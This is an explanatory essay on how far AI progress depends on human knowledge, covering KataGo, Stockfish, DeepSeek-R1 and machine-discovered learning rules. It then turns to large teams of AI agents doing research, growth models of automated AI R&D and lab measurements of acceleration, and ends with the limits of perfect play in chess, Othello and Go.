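Go meets all four conditions, so it offers a cleaner test of whether built-in knowledge still has value. David Wu's KataGo, like AlphaZero, starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF's training took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the computing, and won 239 of 400 games when both programs used 1,600 simulations per move.

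Wu measured the contribution of each improvement by leaving it out of a two-day training run. The last column of the table shows the full program's rating advantage as the multiple of training that would give the same gain.

| Component left out | Specific to Go? | Elo points lost | Training factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | no | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with cleaned-up targets | no | 53 | 1.25 |
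| Whole-board summaries inside the network | no | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | no | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | yes | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | yes | 161 | 1.55 |

Multiplying the factors gives about 3.6 for the general improvements and 2.6 for the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 together, so most of the measured saving came from the general improvements. Wu suspects that the short runs underestimate the total, and attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

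The mixed searches address a conflict in AlphaZero's method. Each game yields only one result for training the value estimates, so these benefit most from quick games, but the move probabilities improve only if the search is long enough for its results to differ from the network's. In its main run, KataGo searched at length on a quarter of its turns and briefly on the rest, and trained only on the turns with long searches. This uses no knowledge of Go, though the best split may vary by game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which investigated similar savings on a limited computing budget, cautions that the same computing may need to be used differently to finish more long Go games than to collect more searched chess positions.

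The ownership prediction uses the structure of Go. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result shows only that something was wrong, but a record of who finally owned each point shows where. This extra target comes from the finished board and the rules, and contains no human opinion about good moves. KataGo's inputs draw more on human knowledge, since they mark ladders, which AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn.

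Sutton predicted that built-in knowledge eventually makes progress level off, but KataGo's progress shows little sign of that. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developers later trained networks for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the original 513, and the program became stronger still, though it remained vulnerable to specially trained opponents. AlphaZero was a valuable demonstration of how little a program needs to be told, but it was an inefficient way to get a strong Go player.

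### Stockfish's hybrid

Chess programs have come to rely more on learning, but they still use human design. Stockfish, for example, looks ahead with *alpha-beta search*, which skips lines that cannot change its choice. Suppose it has found a move for White that guarantees an evaluation of at least +0.3. If Black has a reply to a second move that holds White to at most +0.1, Stockfish can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies.

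For years, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the network as trained on the program's evaluations of millions of positions after a moderately deep search. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the program gained about 100 Elo points, even though the network halved the number of positions it could examine per second.

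Sutton's prediction came true for how Stockfish judges positions. The developers deleted the handcrafted formula in 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in a Lichess forum thread. The release notes for Stockfish 16.1 describe the evaluation as fully neural.

Much of the replacement knowledge came from self-play by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method. The release notes for Stockfish 14 credit Leela's team with billions of evaluated positions, and those for Stockfish 18 give a figure of over 100 billion. Stockfish learns Leela's evaluations in a compact form and applies them quickly in a search that people designed. Its developers also still choose the network's inputs. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained strength from new inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

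This combination beats the purer design in competition. Stockfish defeated Leela by 57.5 points to 42.5 in the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship, a lead of about 50 Elo points, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Leela had also lost the five previous finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. In April 2026 Stockfish beat a program called Reckless to win its twelfth title in a row. These results show that removing the most human knowledge has not produced the best chess program, even with years of additional computing since AlphaZero. They don't prove that alpha-beta search is better in general, because Stockfish's margins over Leela are modest and the two programs run on different kinds of processor.

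### Reasoning without human examples

Language models provide a harder test because their tasks vary so much and many lack a clear score. For *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models from the same starting point. One, R1-Zero, was given no examples of how to reason. For 10,400 training steps it answered questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and was rewarded only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the requested format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. During training its reasoning became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

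R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues built the other model, R1, to fix this and to handle a wider range of requests. They first trained the starting model to imitate a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which produced Dev1, and then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to produce Dev2. They then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples (a figure from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024) and finished with more reinforcement learning, partly on human preferences.

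| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024, % correct | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % correct | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
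| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers), % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

Dev2 is the most informative comparison with R1-Zero, because both learned reasoning from results but Dev2 began with readable examples. Dev2 did worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, and better at programming and following instructions. On the AIME, which has only 30 problems, they differed by about one problem. These results are compatible with Guo and colleagues' suspicion that human patterns of reasoning can restrict what a model explores. But Dev2 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, so the results don't isolate the effect of the examples. R1's further gains don't isolate it either, because they came with more data and training.

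R1-Zero also removed less human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did, because it left out human demonstrations only in the last stage of training. The starting model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve.

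Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human-written questions from that last stage. Their model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check both the task and the answer. The model's reward for inventing a task is 1 minus its success rate on that task, or zero if it always or never succeeds. The reward for a task it solves in one of eight attempts is therefore 7/8, which steers the model towards problems at the edge of its ability.

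Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, against 48.6 for the best earlier model trained on human-selected problems. Part of that lead comes from starting with a model specialized in code. Absolute Zero's average works out to about 46.8 when it starts from the same general model as the earlier record-holder. Several models trained on human-selected problems also scored higher in mathematics alone. Self-made tasks can thus come close to replacing human-written ones where a computer can check the answers, but Zhao and colleagues still needed to start with a model trained on human text. The method improved their larger models more than their smaller ones.

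### Learning rules found by machine

Even AlphaZero and R1-Zero learned by rules that people wrote, such as the formula for advantage. Oh et al. (2025) had a computer discover the learning rule too. A neural network called the meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network starts out random. Many agents learn from it in different environments. The system then measures how well they do and adjusts the meta-network so that future agents learn better.

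In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had already used toy environments to find a rule that worked to some extent on Atari games. The 2025 team discovered a new rule directly on 57 Atari games and tested it on other collections of games without further adjustment. The rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and it improved when the researchers added more varied environments. This is good support for Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery instead of discoveries, although people still chose the environments and designed the procedure that searches for rules.

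A general algorithm can also save human labour. As *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* points out, specialized algorithms often perform better on their own kind of task, but retuning them for a new one takes expertise and a lot of computing.

### The price in computing and legibility

Human knowledge often substitutes for computing. Human games gave the imitation network in DeepMind's experiment an early lead over AlphaGo Zero, and Go-specific additions cut the training KataGo needed by a factor of about 2.6. Removing such knowledge is worthwhile when computing is plentiful, or when the same method has to work on tasks that nobody understands well enough to supply shortcuts. Discovering a learning rule moves the computing to an earlier stage. Training hundreds of agents in parallel takes a lot of it, but other researchers can reuse the resulting rule.

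How much legibility a system loses when human knowledge is removed depends on what that knowledge was doing. AlphaGo's networks were already unreadable when they learned from human games, so AlphaGo Zero lost little legibility by dropping those games. Stockfish lost more, because its old formula expressed each judgement in chess concepts that a person could inspect. In language models, the reasoning itself becomes harder to read. DeepSeek had to reward R1 for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly lowered its performance. Oh and colleagues' agents make predictions whose meaning nobody specified, and the researchers had to study the predictions afterwards to learn that some anticipate large rewards. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

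## Can many AI researchers working in parallel keep improving AI?

People designed every program from AlphaGo to MuZero, but AI systems now do part of the research behind their own successors. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of these systems at once, and large teams of copies have solved famous problems within days. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, capabilities appear to be rising about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, largely because of AI. But N times as many researchers generally produce less than N times as much progress, a shortfall called the *parallelisation penalty*. Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends on the size of this penalty, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how much researchers can achieve without more computing power for experiments.

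### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that singularities can form, even when the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof. Each agent was a copy of a language model that could work through a task over many steps, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

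OpenAI launched the first agents after September 1, using an internal model whose training had begun on August 28. It divided them into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that the flows can break down. The rest worked on the other open Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier questions.

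One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

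The researchers encouraged the groups to explore different approaches and later passed findings between them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, condensed the most useful insights from each group for use in new prompts, including those given to the group that found the proof. Keeping the groups apart at first prevents a tempting wrong idea in one group from misleading all the others.

The agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, and a released model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. On Navier–Stokes alone, the 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the Euler proof. The actual total is probably lower because OpenAI moved agents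 to the problem gradually. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the number of agents. OpenAI has not published a comparison in which 100 or 1,000 agents attempted Navier–Stokes with the same model and hints. The model improved midway, and people chose the target, redirected the agents and supplied the Euler proof. OpenAI also started the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, which was a reason to think such problems were within reach.

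Human mathematicians had done much of the groundwork, too. According to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers produced a force that was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI systems supplied the missing step. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working with AI models, had been using, though Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof was totally different from theirs.

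A much smaller team had produced a result on the Riemann hypothesis the month before. The hypothesis, still open at the time, concerns the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, all the zeros that determine the primes lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had raised this proven minimum to 67.2%.

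Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. When he asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's arguments and proved the new result again from scratch. Sumner mostly offered encouragement. The advance came from combining several existing lines of research. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of what the agents used on Navier–Stokes. The 650 failures suggest that trying more ideas can matter less than following a few of them further, though the two problems differ too much to show that 60 agents are as good as 10,000.

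### More attempts or more teamwork

The simplest way to use many agents is to have each one attempt the problem alone. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

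Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this in practice in *Large Language Monkeys*. In one test, an openly available model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had to repair real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with a single attempt. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. The formula predicts that 250 attempts would have fixed practically every fault if all of them had been equally hard. The model's chance of success per attempt must therefore have been close to zero on many faults, and a stronger model would help more with those than additional copies of the same one.

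Researchers also need a way to find the successful attempt among the failures. Automatic tests did this for the software faults. Brown and colleagues chose the most common answer or had another model score the attempts on mathematics problems without an automatic check. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although correct answers kept turning up among the samples. Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of wrong ones, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for large groups of agents. AI research has no equivalent, because the only sure way to learn whether a new training method still works in a much larger model is to train the larger model.

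Agents can also divide the work and share what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On planning tasks in which every step depends on the one before, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse. Coordination generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task.

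The tests used small teams and models that are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to a group like OpenAI's. Kim and colleagues also kept the total budget fixed as they added agents, whereas OpenAI greatly increased it. With a large enough budget, a team can waste much of its effort on coordination and still solve a problem that no single agent could.

### The growth equation

Solving one problem with a given model differs from improving the model itself. When agents improve AI, the next generation of agents can be better researchers, but they also face a harder search because their predecessors have used up the easier improvements. Economists represent these effects with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth in the 1990s:

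dA/dt = a · L^λ · A^(1−β).

For AI, the terms have the following meanings:

- *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much a laboratory can get out of a fixed amount of computing. If *A* doubles, the same result takes half the computing.
- *dA/dt* is the rate at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- *λ* sets the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and the closer λ comes to 0, the less extra researchers add.
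- *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed research staff keeps *A* growing by the same percentage every year. At higher values, the percentage shrinks as *A* rises.
- *a* is a constant that covers everything else, including the computing available for experiments.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a laboratory suddenly has 10,000 times as many researchers of the same quality. Then L^λ rises by a factor of 10,000^0.5, which is 100, so research goes 100 times as fast. Duplicated work, waiting, coordination and less promising ideas use up 99% of the added effort. Nobody knows the value of λ for AI research, and the speed-up depends heavily on it. If λ were 0.3, the same increase in researchers would make research about 16 times as fast.

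A hundredfold speed-up in research can produce far fewer than a hundred times as many doublings of *A*. Take β = 1, and suppose that the original staff would double *A* in the first year. If the staff stays constant, the equation implies that *A* rises by the same absolute amount every year, so the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. After 100 years, *A* would be 101 times its starting level, which is between six and seven doublings. The enlarged staff would reach that level in one year, compared with one doubling for the original staff.

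The outlook changes if better AI also increases the number of researchers. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and substituting L = kA gives

dA/dt = a · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by *A* turns this into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = a · k^λ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as *A* rises. If they are equal, *A* grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

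For example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, every doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though physical limits would stop real software long before that. With the same λ but β = 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Both cases have the same severe parallelisation penalty, so the penalty alone does not determine whether progress accelerates.

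### Harder ideas, serial steps and faster researchers

The best-known evidence on β comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of research effort with the progress it produced. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster.

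The figure for chips is compatible with accelerating growth, even though the figures as a group seem pessimistic. When growth is steady, the equation implies that each doubling of *L* supports λ/β doublings of *A*. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, so λ/β is about 5. Because this ratio is above 1, progress would have accelerated if chips could have supplied their own researchers in proportion to their transistor count. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a ratio of about a third, well below that threshold.

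Some work also has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up when a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 95% of a project can be divided among workers, 10,000 of them finish it about 20 times as fast as one would. A million do hardly better, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. For example, OpenAI's run took 88 hours to find the proof and then 17 to formalize it. If more agents had cut the search time to zero but formalization still took 17 hours, the whole run would have been only about six times as fast.

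Making researchers faster runs into these limits less than adding more researchers does. If everyone in a laboratory thinks, writes and talks 100 times as fast, every step takes less time, including steps that must happen in sequence, and the right-hand side of the growth equation rises 100-fold. With λ = 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers at the old speed would raise it only tenfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this distinction to define a "4x serial labor acceleration" as one that is as useful as having all employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. At λ = 0.5, matching that by adding staff would take 16 times as many people.

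AI systems can outnumber human researchers and work faster. However, a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish, and the laboratory can speed up the run only by using more or better chips.

### Would software progress run away, or run short of computing?

Researchers disagree about whether AI could dramatically speed up its own improvement without more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue that it quite possibly could. They consider AI systems able to do all the work of AI researchers and ask whether each doubling of research effort would more than double the level of the software (λ/β greater than 1). Estimates from computer vision and language models suggest that it might, but the research group Epoch AI estimated a ratio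 somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They allowed for diminishing returns and for a limit on how efficient software can become. Their model gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures depend heavily on Davidson and Houlden's judgements about parameters that nobody has measured well, but they show that even the leading proponents of such an acceleration expect it to be limited.

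The main objection is that AI research needs both labour and computing, and running more AI researchers on the same chips would add only labour. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models. Historical estimates of λ/β may also be too high. The number of researchers and their computing grew together, so a calculation that leaves out computing overstates how much the researchers contributed.

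Economists express the objection with a formula for research output *R* in which *C* is the computing for experiments and *L* is labour:

R = [α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight of computing, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Let *C*, *L* and *R* all start at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so even unlimited labour cannot raise output above α^(1/ρ) while computing stays fixed. This ceiling depends heavily on ρ. With α = 0.5, it is 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

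In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that researchers can get more out of each chip. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware. With abundant labour, they can also choose experiments well, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. These replies are strongest for small experiments. If an improvement's value shows only at the scale of the largest models, a laboratory has enough compute for only a few tests, and each new generation of larger models increases the compute each test needs.

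The available data don't settle this question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily labour replaces computing, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour and computing appeared to be substitutes when the paper counted computing in the ordinary way, but complements when it counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its leading models. The second result implies a limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress without more computing. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to tell which result is right. Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have therefore called for direct experiments, such as giving research teams different amounts of computing and comparing their progress.

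### What the laboratories have measured

Three leading laboratories have released figures on how much AI helps their own research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

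Success also depended strongly on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write code for serving models to users. This unevenness matters because of Amdahl's law. OpenAI had noted in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It named computing as another bottleneck.

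The amount of AI labour has risen much faster than the measured rate of progress. iXBT reports that agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per OpenAI researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as before. On OpenAI's version of an index of AI capabilities that Epoch AI maintains, progress has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough, because much of the period came before the surge in agent use and an agent's workday is worth less than a person's, but it suggests that hours of agent work are not a good measure of research.

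OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. In the growth equation, losing 40% of the staff slows research to 0.6^λ of its former rate. Agents that make up for this loss multiply research speed by about 1.3 if λ is 0.5, and by about 1.7 if λ is 1, meaning there is no parallelisation penalty. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but these suggest that the agents are useful but cannot yet replace researchers. Staff also credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, although one said that Codex had contributed key insights.

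Google DeepMind reported less effect. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human corrections. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30% was not statistically significant, so the data don't show whether progress really accelerated. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing.

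Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He told the Financial Times that the company was moving faster because of advances in *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to develop their successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). The two statements need not conflict, since Google had released more models in the meantime. Unlike the October finding, however, his remarks as Mint reports them include no measurements.

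The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that the overall pace had doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

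METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the change. This answers a doubt Todd raised earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a single impressive Anthropic model might merely reflect an unusually large increase in computing. However, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the evidence also comes from unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders cannot test.

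Measures closer to the individual researcher gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if code quality has not changed, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. One would expect the drop from 12 to 8 to about 2 if coding has sped up far more than the rest of research.

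A doubled rate of progress does not show that λ exceeds β. At λ = 0.5, a single fourfold increase in effective research labour would also double the rate. Progress would then slow again as ideas became harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the rate to keep rising with each generation of models, without a matching increase in computing or staff. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot examine METR's reasons because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

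## How far above the best humans can a system get?

No Go program can beat perfect play, however fast AI research becomes. Perfect play is the ceiling in every such game, and the gap between it and the best human varies by game. Noughts and crosses has no gap, because any careful adult plays perfectly. In chess the gap looks fairly small when measured by ratings, and in Go it looks larger, though nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is in either game. Work outside games has limits too, but we can't infer much from those limits about how close people already are to them.

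### Perfect play and solved games

In games without chance or hidden information, such as chess, Go and Othello, every position has a definite result if neither side makes a mistake. Solving a game means finding that result for the starting position. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels. In an *ultra-weakly* solved game, people know the result but not how to achieve it. In a *weakly* solved game, people also know a strategy that secures the result from the start with reasonable computing resources. In a *strongly* solved game, people know the result of every position. Researchers weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw.

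Takizawa did the same for Othello, which is also a draw, as human experts had predicted. Othello has about 10^28 positions, but his search covered only about 1.5 × 10^18 of them, or roughly one in 7 billion. To prove that Black can at least draw, he needed only one good move for Black in each position, but had to cover every reply by White. The same goes for White. Takizawa listed the nearly 3 million positions with 50 empty squares and picked 2,587 whose results would settle the whole game if he had guessed them correctly. He then confirmed the guesses by solving about 1.5 billion later positions.

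Go has about 10^172 positions, far too many for this approach. Takizawa speculates that chess could be the next famous game to be solved, but thinks it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power.

A perfect player does not necessarily get the best results against fallible opponents. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may only draw even when its opponent blunders. A program that set traps might win more games against the same people. The ceiling therefore applies to the result a player can guarantee, while a rating measures its results against particular opponents.

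### Draws compress the chess scale

AlphaZero's 1,000-game match against Stockfish shows how draws affect ratings. It won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, so its score was

(155 + ½ × 839) / 1,000 = 0.5745.

Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference:

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52.

AlphaZero won 96% of the 161 games against Stockfish that had a winner. That alone would correspond to a lead of about 565 points, but counting the draws removes almost all of it. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero's 91.2% score against the computer champion Elmo corresponds to a lead of about 406 points. Draws may not explain the whole difference, because Elmo may also have been weaker relative to AlphaZero than Stockfish was.

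Draws also limit how high a chess rating can go. If a program can draw half its games against any opponent, no opponent can score more than 75% against it or lead it by more than 191 rating points. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used this reasoning in *Truth From Zero?* to put perfect chess at no more than 3,500 to 3,600. He assumed that a slightly randomized version of the best programs of 2017 would score at least 10% to 15% against any strategy. Stockfish was then rated 3,226 in the Top Chess Engine Championship, and adding the rating lead implied by those scores gives about 3,530 to 3,610.

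A reader, Peter Gerdes, objected that a perfect player could steer the game towards the positions where Stockfish goes wrong, so perfect play might rate far higher than existing programs' ratings suggest. Regan replied that his assumption is testable, since a program that scored over 90% against the randomized Stockfish would refute it. Stockfish has since closed part of the gap he estimated between existing programs and perfect play, gaining about 100 rating points from its first neural network alone.

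Regan also compared the programs of 2017 with the best humans. AlphaZero was less than 700 Elo points ahead in chess, while AlphaGo Zero in Go and AlphaZero in shogi were more than 1,500 ahead. By the Elo formula, a player 700 points behind still scores nearly 2 points in 100 games, mostly through draws. A player 1,500 points behind wins about one game in 5,600. These leads are rough, since ratings differ between lists even for chess programs. Another well-known list put Stockfish above 3,400 when the championship had it at 3,226.

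### How many stones?

Go players also measure a gap in strength by the handicap, which is the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Before strong programs existed, they used it to guess how far the best players were from perfect play. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, a forum post by BobMyers (2005), cites an estimate from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* that God would be three ranks, or about three stones, above the top professionals. One professional reportedly said he would want four stones if his life depended on the game.

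The best recent evidence comes from a match in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Two stones are worth about 18 points of territory. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Shin chose the handicap himself because he thought humans cannot win an even game and three stones would favour him, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

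In the first game, Shin said KataGo's second move was so unusual that it made a month of preparation useless, although he thought the move was a mistake of about one point. He resigned when he was almost 29 points behind. In the second game, he used a long standard corner sequence to settle about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. This left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game, and Shin won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

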